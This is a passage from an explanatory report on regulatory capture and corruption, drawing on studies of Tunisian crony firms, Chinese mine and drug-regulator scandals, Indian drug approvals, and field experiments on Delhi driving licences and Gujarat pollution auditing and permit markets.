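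The size of the effect is uncertain. The 2015 version estimates it to be as high as 25 percent over ten years, but this figure is for firms with a connected chief executive, and it compares entry into new sectors with entry into sectors that already had connected firms. Comparing the new sectors that connected firms entered with those they did not requires adding two of the regression's coefficients. The sum shows employment growth about 8 points lower in the sectors entered by firms with connected owners, but about 11 points higher in those entered by firms with connected chief executives. The 2016 version is a better test because it directly compares sectors that connected firms entered with sectors they did not.

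The sectors that connected firms entered had somewhat more young businesses than other sectors, and the same sectors did not lag in other countries. This suggests that the firms did not simply pick sectors that were going to grow slowly anyway. The published article, *Pyramid capitalism* (Diwan, Keefer and Schiffbauer, 2018), calls the evidence that their entry caused the slower growth "ample, though not definitive", and adds that labour productivity in manufacturing also grew more slowly where connected firms had entered. The loss to the whole country could be smaller than the gap between sectors, because some workers may have found jobs elsewhere.

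### Firms and regimes missing from the data

Tunisia's confiscation list includes only firms that the family still owned when the regime fell. It omits businesses that had failed or that relatives had sold, which makes the family look more successful than it was. Rijkers and colleagues repeated their analysis using only firms that were still operating in 2010, and the pattern held. This makes the comparison between the family's firms and other firms fairer, but the family's failed businesses are still missing.

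A firm may also have succeeded before it became connected. The Indonesian businessman Prajogo Pangestu founded the Barito Pacific group in 1976, and Suharto's daughter joined only in 1992. If rulers' relatives join firms that are already thriving, a simple comparison of connected and unconnected firms overstates the benefit of the connection, because it includes gains that came earlier. This is less of a problem in Tunisia, where relatives had started most of the connected firms themselves. In one Tunisian case, the connection clearly came first. Sakhr El Materi married the president's daughter in 2004 and two years later bought a state-owned car dealership, whose import quota then rose almost fourfold.

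Other errors make connections look less valuable than they are. Tunisia's list includes the family but not businessmen who had cultivated officials. Their firms are in the comparison group, so the measured gap is probably too small.

The main limitation is that in two of the three countries, researchers got records or a list of names only after a ruler had fallen. The World Bank says Tunisia's statistical office and finance ministry provided the data after the revolution. Regimes that fell amid anger about corruption may have been more corrupt than those that survived, or just less able to suppress protest. Fisman's study is an exception because its ratings and share prices were available while Suharto was in office, but it needed a working stock market and one dominant ruler. Fisman notes that in India a researcher would have to add up a firm's ties to many separate government bodies. Surveys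 can cover countries whose rulers are still in power, but they depend on what firms are willing to admit.

Outside assessments were a poor substitute for company records while these governments were in power. The World Economic Forum repeatedly ranked Ben Ali's Tunisia as Africa's most competitive economy. The World Bank has since acknowledged that it accepted the regime's image of itself, and that the bureaucratic language of its reports hid how serious the barriers to entry were.

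### Tunisia after the family left

Confiscating the firms did not remove the restrictions that had protected them. In 2014 the World Bank reported that the regulatory system remained largely in place. The three researchers wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that nearly 60 percent of the economy was still in sectors with barriers to entry.

The family had owned only some of the firms in those sectors, and the rest were still collecting rents. According to the same article, incoming international calls to Tunisia cost about 20 times the open-market price. The companies that profited had no ties to the ousted president for which a court could punish them, and they had good reason to defend the rules. Parliament replaced the 1993 investment code with a new law in 2016. The 2014 figures predate that law, so they cannot show how far it opened the protected sectors to competitors.

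## Safety regulators: drug approvals and workplace deaths

Protected companies in Tunisia cost their customers money, but when officials are lenient with a company that runs a mine or makes medicines, workers and patients can die. The best evidence comes from China, where workplace accidents killed more than 83,000 people in 2009, or about one worker in 10,000.

### Deaths at connected companies

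Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied listed Chinese companies in mining, oil, chemicals, smelting and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top managers had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank. Their data cover 1,332 deaths, taken mainly from company reports and government accident records. These records were very incomplete until 2008, when disclosure rules became stricter.

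Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. At those rates, a company with 10,000 workers would have almost one death a year if connected and about one every four years if not. Connected companies were larger and more common in construction and coal, but after adjusting for size, industry, province and several other differences, their death rate was still about three times as high.

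Some companies gained or lost a connected manager during the six years. They had more than twice the death rate while they employed one. The same companies also had fewer problems with regulators during those years:

| Share of years with | Connected manager | No connected manager |
|---|---|---|
| A reported major safety violation, when nobody died | 0% | 4.6% |
| A reported major safety violation, when somebody died | 16% | 15.8% |
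| A fine for pollution | 7.1% | 17% |

The violations come from newspaper reports, so the table misses minor ones. The zero is based on few cases, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The evidence for a difference in pollution fines is stronger. Together, the results suggest that inspectors left connected companies alone until someone died.

The researchers tested several other explanations, including that connected managers were bad at their jobs. If so, their companies should have earned less, but their return on assets was 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points higher. Skipping safety measures could account for much of the difference. China requires companies to set aside money for safety, which averages about 0.7 percent of revenue in chemicals and 1 percent in coal, and comes to 2 percent of project costs in construction.

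Connected companies might also differ in how honestly they report deaths. Accidents that kill three or more people are harder to hide, so Fisman and Wang repeated the comparison using only those accidents. The rate at connected companies was more than three times as high as at unconnected companies.

In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies' shares fell over 8 percent further than those of other companies. A death should not have surprised investors much if these companies had hired former officials because they already expected accidents and wanted help with the consequences. The drop makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because nobody assigned managers to companies at random. Fisman and Wang call their evidence suggestive.

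Connected managers often left after a fatal accident, but at 19 of the 26 companies that lost their connection in this way, the manager moved to a senior job elsewhere.

### Making officials answer for deaths

To explain why inspectors would avoid connected companies, Fisman and Wang set out a model in which an inspector weighs the trouble of inspecting a company against the damage a fatal accident would do to his career. Suppose a company that skips safety measures has a chance p of a fatal accident in each of two periods, and follows the rules after its first one. The chance of an accident over both periods is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). If an accident costs the inspector D and an inspection costs him a, he will inspect a company he knows to be cutting corners only if:

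p(2 − p)D > a

If p is 10 percent and D, the damage to the inspector's career, is 100, the left side is 19. The burden of inspecting an ordinary company might be 5, so he inspects it. The burden might be 25 for a company run by the former mayor, who still has friends among the inspector's superiors, so he doesn't inspect that one. If the government doubles D, the left side rises to 38 and he inspects the former mayor's company too.

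In 2004 China's central government began to set each province a ceiling on workplace deaths. Many provinces then passed "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets. In provinces that adopted the rules between 2008 and 2013, the death rate was later 86 percent lower at politically connected companies and 30 percent lower at other companies.

Deaths were falling across the country in those years, so the rules account for at most part of the drop. The extra fall at connected companies is better evidence of the rules' effect, and it held when Fisman and Wang compared each company with itself and allowed for trends in each province. But provinces chose whether and when to adopt the rules, and those that relied more on coal were more likely to do so. A limit on deaths also gives officials a reason to hide them, and in later work Fisman and Wang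 found signs that local governments had pushed the reported numbers down.

The rules held officials accountable for deaths but not for pollution, and connected companies may also have started using their influence to avoid pollution fines. After the rules came in, these companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to be fined for pollution, although there had been almost no gap before.

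### Coal mines under provincial control

In March 1998, China's central government handed its 94 "key" state coal mines to the provinces. These mines, which produced nearly half of the country's coal in 2003, had been losing money, and the transfer was meant to give them more reason to earn a profit. The provinces received the mines' taxes and also took over safety supervision, so the same governments gained from output and supervised safety. In February 2001 a new national agency took over safety supervision, while the provinces continued to manage the mines.

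*Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) used data on 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005 to compare the years of provincial supervision with the years before and after. Provincial supervision was associated with 1.0 to 1.3 more deaths per million tonnes of coal, compared with an average of 2.45 over the whole period.

On its own this is weak evidence, since anything else that affected the whole industry in those three years could have caused the rise. Jia and Nie therefore also compared provinces. Each province had a vice-governor responsible for industrial safety, who had been born there in about 43 percent of cases. They assumed that natives could more easily make illicit deals with mine managers, because such deals depend on trust and local ties.

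Under provincial supervision, provinces with a native vice-governor had about four more deaths per million tonnes than the others, when the average was 3.3. With one extreme case excluded (Zhejiang in 1998), the estimated gap was 3.2 deaths in 1998, 2.0 in 1999 and 3.6 in 2000. In every other year it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap disappeared in 2001 although the provinces still managed the mines, which suggests that provincial supervision was the cause.

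Jia and Nie found that higher output did not go with higher death rates, which suggests that the mines had not become more dangerous because they were producing more. The lack of a gap before 1998 counts against the possibility that the central government sent natives to provinces where mines were already dangerous. The result was also similar without the vice-governors whose predecessors had been demoted, whose appointments might have been a response to trouble. Low-skilled workers might also cause accidents, but miners' wages, a rough measure of skill, made no difference.

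Officials and mine owners hid deaths. When 81 miners drowned in Nandan County in July 2001, local officials helped the owner conceal it, and the county's head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over two years. Jia and Nie argue that concealment makes their estimates too low, because a native vice-governor should find it easier to hide deaths. Their argument is plausible, and large state mines probably had better records than small ones.

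The study has no direct evidence of a deal between a vice-governor and a mine. A vice-governor's being born in the province could affect safety in other ways, for instance if native officials were more eager to protect local jobs. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie 2017), reports the same pattern and describes the link between provincial control and deaths as a correlation.

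### China's drug regulator

Governments require companies to get approval before they sell a medicine, and some people propose a similar system for AI. In 1998 China created a national drug regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Its first head, Zheng Xiaoyu, had run a drug factory. According to Yang (2013), in *Regulatory Learning and Its Discontents in China*, he came to the regulator from a job as the government's chief overseer of the drug industry, and friends in the industry had paid for his campaign to get that job.

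On 29 May 2007 a Beijing court sentenced Zheng Xiaoyu, the former head of China's drug regulator, to death for taking bribes worth 6.49 million yuan (about $850,000) and to seven years in prison for dereliction of duty, according to Xinhua's *Former drug chief sentenced to death* (2007). China executed him on 10 July.

A drug approval was valuable partly because of price controls. The government capped the prices of common medicines but left companies freer to set the prices of new ones, and the regulator defined "new" broadly. A company could turn a tablet into an injection or add a harmless ingredient, get it approved as a new drug and escape the cap, even when the medicine was no improvement.

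Some companies obtained approvals by paying Zheng through his wife and son. One paid the son 730,000 yuan in salary, though he never worked there. Others bribed Cao Wenzhuang, who ran the office that registered drugs, or hired agents near the regulator's headquarters who advertised help with paperwork and sold access. Some submitted invented data or passed off another manufacturer's medicine as their own sample. Staff at the regulator also sold copies of honest companies' applications to their competitors.

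An executive told a Chinese newspaper that officials never rejected companies that did not pay, but kept them waiting, which is extortion. The same officials also sold approvals for untested drugs, which fits capture better because the companies were getting something they had no right to.

Much of the damage came from reforms that the regulator had too few staff to carry out. It had to check whether medicines approved under the provinces' varying standards met a single national standard. The office in charge had fewer than 20 people, and in one three-month period the regulator passed 147,900 medicines. Over 65 working days, that is more than 110 medicines per person per day. Provincial governments and companies had lobbied hard against a strict review because it would have closed local factories.

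Zheng also ordered every drug factory to meet international manufacturing standards by July 2004. When it became clear that many would miss the deadline, he let the provinces certify the factories. About 1,000 factories had passed between 1999 and 2002, and the provinces passed nearly 5,000 in about a year. As with the coal mines, the central government had given the job of inspection to officials who would suffer if a local firm closed.

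The Washington Times (2007) reported that the regulator had approved six medicines that turned out to be fake, and that one antibiotic had killed at least 10 people. Yang blames lax approval and certification for several such disasters, but does not trace any particular death to a bribe. The evidence that corruption caused deaths is therefore weaker than the evidence that it occurred, because a badly run factory can poison patients even if its approval was honest.

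The scandal also came to light late. Gao Chun, a researcher at a drug company, visited the regulator and its predecessor 35 times between 1995 and 2003 to report fraud, and officials once threatened to detain him. Another researcher spent about ten months in custody after reposting an essay about bribes to Cao. The Communist Party had a discipline officer inside the agency, but he achieved little. In March 2006 the party replaced him with an outsider who reported to its central discipline commission, and in the first half of that year her team received 886 letters and visits from informants. If another regulator had an equally corrupt head but no such outsider, the corruption might never be exposed, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how common such corruption is.

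Zheng's successor, Shao Mingli, had different officials accept, assess and decide on applications, and rotated staff between posts. Employees gave up more than 3.5 million shares in drug companies. The regulator placed about 1,300 inspectors in high-risk factories and moved them every two years. Companies withdrew 6,441 applications in the first half of 2007, apparently because they expected to fail a real review. But by Yang's account, about 150,000 existing approvals lacked adequate evidence, and companies could buy software that produced false records for inspectors.

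In March 2008 China put its drug regulator under the Ministry of Health, whereas Mexico's telecom reform had freed the regulator from its ministry. Independence protects the public only if someone outside the agency can examine its decisions, and Zheng had plenty of independence without close supervision by ministers or the legislature.

### Experts chosen by the applicant

India's drug regulator, the CDSCO, had a stated mission of meeting the "demands and requirements of the pharmaceutical industry", according to the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare's *The Functioning of the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO)* (2012). It had filled only 124 of its 327 permanent posts. Nine senior officers dealt with about 20,000 applications a year, as well as 700 parliamentary questions and about 150 court cases.

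The committee asked for the approval papers of 42 medicines. CHEManager's *Probe Uncovers Serious Problems with India's Drug Regulator* notes that the files on several controversial drugs had disappeared. NDTV reported that the committee reviewed 39 medicines and found that 11 had not gone through the required final stage of testing on patients. Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, adds that companies had tested two others on 21 and 46 patients instead of the required 100. Non-medical staff had approved four drugs without a final trial or an expert opinion.

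The committee found that most of the opinions experts did give offered no scientific evidence. It also said it had documents showing that many opinions were "actually written by the invisible hands of drug manufacturers" and that the experts only signed them.

This can work without a bribe. Suppose 20 specialists are qualified to judge a drug, and five of them sincerely believe it is safe to sell without a local trial. If the regulator picks four of the 20 at random, all four will be in favour about one time in 1,000. If the company picks them, it can send in four honest, favourable letters every time, even though three quarters of the specialists would not approve the drug.

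A busy doctor may also be glad to sign a letter that the company has drafted. A doctor who refuses is unlikely to be asked again, or to get the travel and research money that may come with such requests. There may be no offence to punish, as when a firm offers an inspector a later job.

Expert letters matter most to a regulator that cannot judge the evidence itself. The Health Secretary told the committee that doctors did not want to work for CDSCO, so its staff had little basis to challenge a professor's opinion.

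This evidence comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than most cases do. The law required trials, companies benefited when officials waived them, and the committee had documents suggesting that the companies played a part in the waivers. The committee did not show that patients came to harm, because it deliberately left aside the scientific merits of the drugs. The share of drugs without proper trials, 11 out of 39, cannot be generalized to all Indian approvals, because the committee chose which drugs to examine and included controversial ones. SpicyIP (2012), an Indian legal blog, pointed out that the findings also do not cover the quality of manufacturing in Indian factories.

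A regulator can stop companies from choosing their own experts by selecting the experts at random, much as an experiment in India changed who chose auditors, but this does not help if officials can ignore the experts' opinions. China's regulator had already been doing this since 1998, drawing seven or eight specialists at random for each new drug from a list of 591. But the experts saw only the company's papers, and officials could ignore an unfavourable opinion or ask somebody else. Some of the experts also took bribes.

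The Indian committee wanted CDSCO to rewrite its mission to serve public health alone, and to check temporary staff for conflicts of interest. The health minister, Ghulam Nabi Azad, told Parliament that the government had appointed three experts to investigate. They were supposed to report within two months but took until November. According to Down To Earth, their report became public only after an activist, Anand Rai, filed a right-to-information request. Rai called the report biased in favour of the drug industry.

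## Field experiments on testers, auditors and inspectors

Companies in China and India that got lenient treatment may have differed from the rest in other ways, which could also explain their safety records. Four experiments in India avoid this problem because researchers randomly assigned the rules or incentives. One took place at Delhi's driving licence offices, and in the other three, researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the western state of Gujarat.

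### Driving licences in Delhi

In 2004 a Delhi resident who wanted to drive a car first applied for a learner's licence. He needed proof of age and address and a medical certificate, and had to pass a 20-question written test. After 30 days he could take a road test for the permanent licence. The fees came to 450 rupees (about $10), and anyone who failed had to wait a week to try again.

Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, followed 822 men through this process. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private business, paid for the project and ran it. Its recruiters approached men outside four licensing offices, and the team divided them at random into three groups:

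- The comparison group simply tried to get a licence.
- The bonus group could earn 2,000 rupees, more than a third of an average month's pay, by getting the permanent licence within 31 days of the learner's licence.
- The lesson group could take up to 15 free driving lessons straight away.

Men who obtained a licence then took a surprise driving test. The examiner came from a private driving school and did not know which group each man belonged to. He first asked each man to identify the brake, accelerator and clutch and to describe the gears. Anyone who got these wrong failed without taking the road part of the test.

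| | Comparison | Bonus | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained a licence | 37% | 65% | 45% |
| Days from learner's to permanent licence | 48 | 30 | 53 |
| Failed the surprise test outright | 61% | 69% | 11% |
| Hired an agent | 78% | 78% | 59% |

The last three rows cover only the men who got a licence. Most of the licensed men in the comparison and bonus groups could not answer basic questions about how a car works.

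Being in a hurry to get a licence made much more difference to a man's success than being able to drive. Among the men who applied, the bonus raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, while the lessons raised it by 5, which could be due to chance. The team lost touch with 13 percent of the comparison group and 15 percent of the lesson group, but only 4 percent of the bonus group. This could have exaggerated the effect of the bonus, but the bonus group would still have done better if the missing men in the other two groups had got licences as often as the bonus group did.

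### What the agents sold

Agents, private go-betweens who offer to help with the paperwork, are illegal in India, but they approached 86 percent of the men who eventually got a driving licence. Among men in the comparison group who got a licence, 94 percent of those without an agent took the official road test, compared with 12 percent of those with one. Hiring an agent added about 720 rupees to a total cost that was otherwise about 560. Only seven men in the study bribed an official directly.

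Men who hired agents were also much more likely to fail the surprise test. Since the men decided for themselves whether to hire one, this might only mean that bad drivers were keener to have help. The team therefore sent six actors to 224 agents, with a randomly chosen story each day. An actor who could drive and had all his papers got an average final price of 1,278 rupees. The other stories produced these results:

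| What the actor said | Agents who could get him a licence | Average final price (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| He could not drive and had no time to learn | 100% | 1,341 |
| He had no proof of age | 81% | 1,607 |
| He had no proof of address | 50% | 2,563 |
| He needed the licence in less than 30 days | 8% | 1,975 |
| He could not come back to the office | 5% | 1,595 |

Every agent was willing to help a man who could not drive get a licence, at almost the normal price. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what an official's superiors can check. Documents and dates stay in the file, but a superior cannot tell afterwards whether an applicant drove well, or at all. The bribes therefore let applicants skip the driving test, the one requirement that protects other people on the road.

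The examiners also seem to have created demand for agents by failing people whether or not they could drive. Among men who took the official test without having hired an agent, 65 percent of the comparison group, 67 percent of the bonus group and 68 percent of the lesson group got their licence at the first attempt. But when these same men took the surprise test, 35 percent of the comparison group, 44 percent of the bonus group and only 12 percent of the lesson group failed outright. If the official test had measured driving, the lesson group should have done much better on it.

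The researchers thought it unlikely that the examiners were just lazy, because an examiner already sitting in the car would need little extra effort to tell a good driver from a bad one. However, these figures cover only men who chose to start without an agent. The evidence that agents paid officials is also indirect, because the researchers did not see agents give officials any money. Agents charged about 600 rupees but saved an applicant about two hours, worth some 80 rupees at the men's average wage. In 81 percent of the conversations with actors, agents said they would take care of the bribes.

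If Bertrand and colleagues are right, the officials were extorting money from good drivers and selling exemptions to bad ones, and both practices discouraged people from learning to drive. Lessons cost about 1,800 rupees in fees and time, three times what an agent charged, and did little to improve a man's chances of getting a licence. The published version of the study, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), concludes that corruption does more than move money from citizens to officials. Krueger had argued the same about import licences. The researchers did not study accidents, and some of the men may have learned to drive after getting their licence.

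### Auditors chosen and paid by the factory

Nobody checked the examiners' results in Delhi, but an experiment in Gujarat tested the effect of such checks. Gujarat is one of India's most industrial states and has some of its most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court decided that government inspections were failing and ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The auditor had to visit in each of three seasons and measure the factory's air and water pollution.

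The court required auditors to have technical qualifications and barred them from working for the same factory more than three years in a row. They could also lose their certificate for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit cost 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the required readings. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely looked at them. Industry sued to have the scheme scrapped on the grounds that the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

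Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
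2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of from the factory.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The factories did not know when the colleges were coming.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

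These rules changed most of the terms in the condition for an honest inspector. An auditor no longer lost a client by reporting a violation, was more likely to be caught hiding one, and was later paid more for accuracy.

### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73 percent of these factories as just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) and 7 percent as above it. The colleges found 19 percent just below the limit and 59 percent above it.

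The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings were spread widely on both sides of it. If factories had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if a captured regulator had set the limit at a level most factories could just meet, the colleges' readings should have clustered there too. The auditors also missed some very clean factories, probably because writing down a plausible number cost less than taking a measurement. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the readings under the old system falsely showed the factory within the limit.

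The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported 39 percent of factories as just below the limit for particulates, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in 2010. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a factory within the limit when they worked under the new rules, which stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest people.

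### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a survey team measured pollution at 408 of the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules; a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the experiment's leaders belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent.

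Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated effect fell by nearly half, to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since these factories had a history of violations. The evidence that factories cleaned up is therefore good, but weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest.

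Factories under the new rules were hardly more likely to meet the legal limits, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times over the limit. An accurate report was therefore a serious threat only to a very dirty factory. In a state where the regulator punished nobody, accurate reports would probably have changed little.

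Under either system, about three in ten factories submitted no audit report in a given year. Some claimed the rules did not apply to them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system the dirtiest factories were especially likely to avoid reporting.

The researchers estimated that the new rules cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They consider these numbers tentative because they had to assume how much harm each unit of pollution does and left out part of the factories' costs.

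### One package

The researchers introduced the rules together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would not work alone:

- If auditors earned more but nobody re-checked their readings, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.
- If colleges re-checked the readings but factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.
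- If the regulator assigned auditors at random but let the price stay too low, auditors could not afford to take the readings.

Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus itself made auditors' reports more accurate. Under the new rules, the pollution levels that auditors reported fell steadily during the first year, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, the reported levels jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while those reported under the old system did not. This suggests that auditors under the new rules had still been understating pollution before the bonus. But anything else that changed for those auditors at the same time could also have caused the jump.

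Under the old system, auditors had no reason to expect re-checks at factories. When colleges did re-check some factories, audit firms whose clients had recently been re-checked reported more accurately. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence, too, as tentative.

In 2013 the researchers knew of no market in which anyone other than the audited firm hired the auditor. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and food safety certifiers all had this conflict of interest, and auditors of AI companies could have it too. The solution may need to vary. An auditor who takes months to understand a client's business would have to stay for more than one year, although a longer stay gives the two sides more time to become friendly.

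### Extra inspections

Gujarat's regulator also sent its own inspectors to factories, but it was short of staff. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run at the same time as the audit experiment, that tested whether more inspections would help. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a random set of factories. Officials normally chose where to inspect, but they could not choose where the extra visits went.

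In an early version of their study, Duflo and colleagues found that the extra visits more than doubled both the inspections and the citations for violations at factories in the treatment group. But the regulator did not find more factories with emissions at least five times the limit, and factories complied only slightly more often.

This seems to be because officials already had a fair idea of where to look. Suppose 10 of 100 factories are extreme polluters and inspectors can make 20 visits. Random visits would find two of them on average. If inspectors instead visit the 20 factories they suspect most, and six of these are extreme polluters, they will find three times as many.

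Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of the regulator and the factories and used the experiment to estimate its main parameters. In the published study, they write that half of the factories got fewer than one inspection a year, while the ones officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Most of the gain came from the extreme polluters, because the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for them. In the 2014 version, they estimated that an average inspection cost a factory about half as much in the treatment group as in the comparison group, because random visits were less likely to reach factories that faced heavy penalties.

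The threefold figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. It also describes the average factory, so officials could be good at finding dirty factories in general and still avoid the few whose owners have powerful friends, as inspectors in China seem to have done. The study found that Gujarat's officials knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would lower emissions.

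Discretion therefore did harm in Delhi, where an examiner could decide the result of a test that nobody else saw, and good in Gujarat, where officials decided which factories to inspect. A bad choice in Gujarat wasted a visit but didn't create a false record. A regulator could keep Gujarat's kind of discretion and still limit favours by letting officials choose most of the visits and drawing the rest at random. If the random visits kept finding serious violations at factories that officials had ignored, the regulator would have reason to ask why officials hadn't chosen those factories.

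### Surat's market in pollution permits

Inspectors and auditors see a factory on only a few days a year, and auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance. A factory could run its filters on the day of a visit and turn them off afterwards. By 2019 the regulator could also use a device in the chimney that measures particulates continuously.

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, studied 318 large coal-burning factories in and around Surat, all of which the regulator had ordered to install these devices. The researchers randomly placed 162 of them in a new market for pollution permits and left 156 under the existing rules, which required each factory to install pollution-control equipment and keep the concentration of its smoke below a limit. The market operated as follows:

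1. The regulator set a cap on the total weight of particulates that the 162 factories could emit in a period of four to six weeks.
2. It gave away permits for 80 percent of the cap, in proportion to each factory's potential emissions, and sold the other 20 percent at weekly auctions.
3. Factories could buy permits from each other or sell the ones they did not need.
4. At the end of the period, any factory with too few permits to cover its measured emissions paid a fine based on the shortfall.

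Permit trading lets factories cut pollution where it is cheapest. Suppose two factories each emit 10 tonnes, and the regulator caps the total at 16. The first can cut a tonne for 1,000 rupees and the second for 4,000. If each cuts two tonnes, the total cost is 10,000 rupees, but if the first cuts all four and sells its spare permits to the second, the cost falls to 4,000. The second factory also has less reason to bribe an inspector, because it can comply by buying permits.

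The experiment ran from September 2019 to April 2021, with a break for India's Covid lockdown. Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others, depending on how emissions were estimated when a device sent no data. The method matters because a factory could hide pollution by letting its device stop sending data. Based on the factories' bids, the market also cut the running costs of pollution control by an estimated 11 percent for a given level of emissions.

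Factories in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time. Before the experiment, factories had met the concentration limits only 66 percent of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because a factory in the market could comply by buying permits while still polluting heavily. The fall in emissions is therefore better evidence that the market worked.

Both groups had continuous monitoring devices, so monitoring alone cannot explain the difference between them. But the market changed several things at once. Its cap was stricter than the old rules, and the regulator tightened it further when permits proved cheap. A formula set the fines, and the regulator fined a couple of factories in the first period, which showed the others that it would enforce the rules. The experiment does not show how much of the reduction a strict limit with automatic fines would have achieved without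 trading.

Under the market, officials no longer had to judge how severely to treat each factory's violations, so factories had fewer lenient decisions to buy. Officials still set the cap and the formula for free permits, and both are worth money to factories. A permanent market would have to avoid rewarding factories for looking dirtier than they are, the way India's import licences rewarded firms for buying idle machines.

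In a brief on the study, Greenstone and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 factories in Surat that burn coal and other solid fuels would bring benefits worth at least 25 times the cost. Most of that benefit comes from lives saved, so the estimate depends on how many people particulates are thought to kill.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat's regulator changed its audit rules in 2015. According to J-PAL, software introduced across the state that March began assigning auditors to factories at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose. Factories pay a fixed price for the audit and submit the report through the same software.

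J-PAL writes that the regulator adopted the reforms tested in the experiment, but it describes only random assignment and the fixed price in detail. It does not mention a central fund, re-checks by colleges or extra pay for accuracy. Without re-checks, an auditor could accept a payment from the factory he is assigned to with little risk of discovery. The 80 percent drop in false reports came from the whole package, so the statewide version may achieve less.

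The regulator also decided to extend the emissions market. SciDev.Net's article *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is setting up a second one in Ahmedabad, while neighbouring Maharashtra is developing a market for sulphur dioxide. Maharashtra also began publishing ratings of large factories in 2017, from one star for the dirtiest to five for the cleanest. J-PAL says that in a pilot, factories with public ratings were more likely to receive a legal notice from the regulator. This preliminary result gives some support to the idea that open records make regulators stricter.

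These reforms took years of work by a regulator that wanted them. The regulator asked researchers to help fix the audit system in 2009. The researchers proposed emissions markets to Indian officials in 2010, an official panel drafted technical standards for the monitoring devices in 2013, and trading started in 2019. A captured regulator would probably not have invited researchers in, so reform had a better chance in these experiments than it usually does.

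The factories were not especially powerful either. Those in the audit experiment had each invested less than 100 million rupees, about $2 million, and few of their owners could have expected a favour from a minister. The factories in Surat were larger, but many of those left out of the market asked to join it, according to the description of *Reducing air pollution*, a podcast on the study. None of the four experiments tested whether an honest auditor would survive a dispute with a company like América Móvil or a firm owned by the president's family.

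The experiments also took the law as given. Random assignment can make an auditor report truthfully that a factory emits twice the legal limit, but if the owners persuade the government to double the limit, the same auditor will truthfully report that the factory complies. Firms can also press the government to undo the reforms themselves. Mexico had to amend its constitution to abolish its telecom regulator, whereas Gujarat's regulator could end the random assignment of auditors by replacing its own guidelines.

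## Comparisons between countries

The experiments in Delhi and Gujarat left the law itself alone. To study places where firms or rulers write the law, researchers compare countries.

### Asking firms who buys the laws

In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed managers in the formerly communist countries of Europe and Central Asia. The banks asked the usual questions about bribes to clerks, and also whether the sale of laws and decrees had affected the managers' businesses. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) used the answers to measure state capture.

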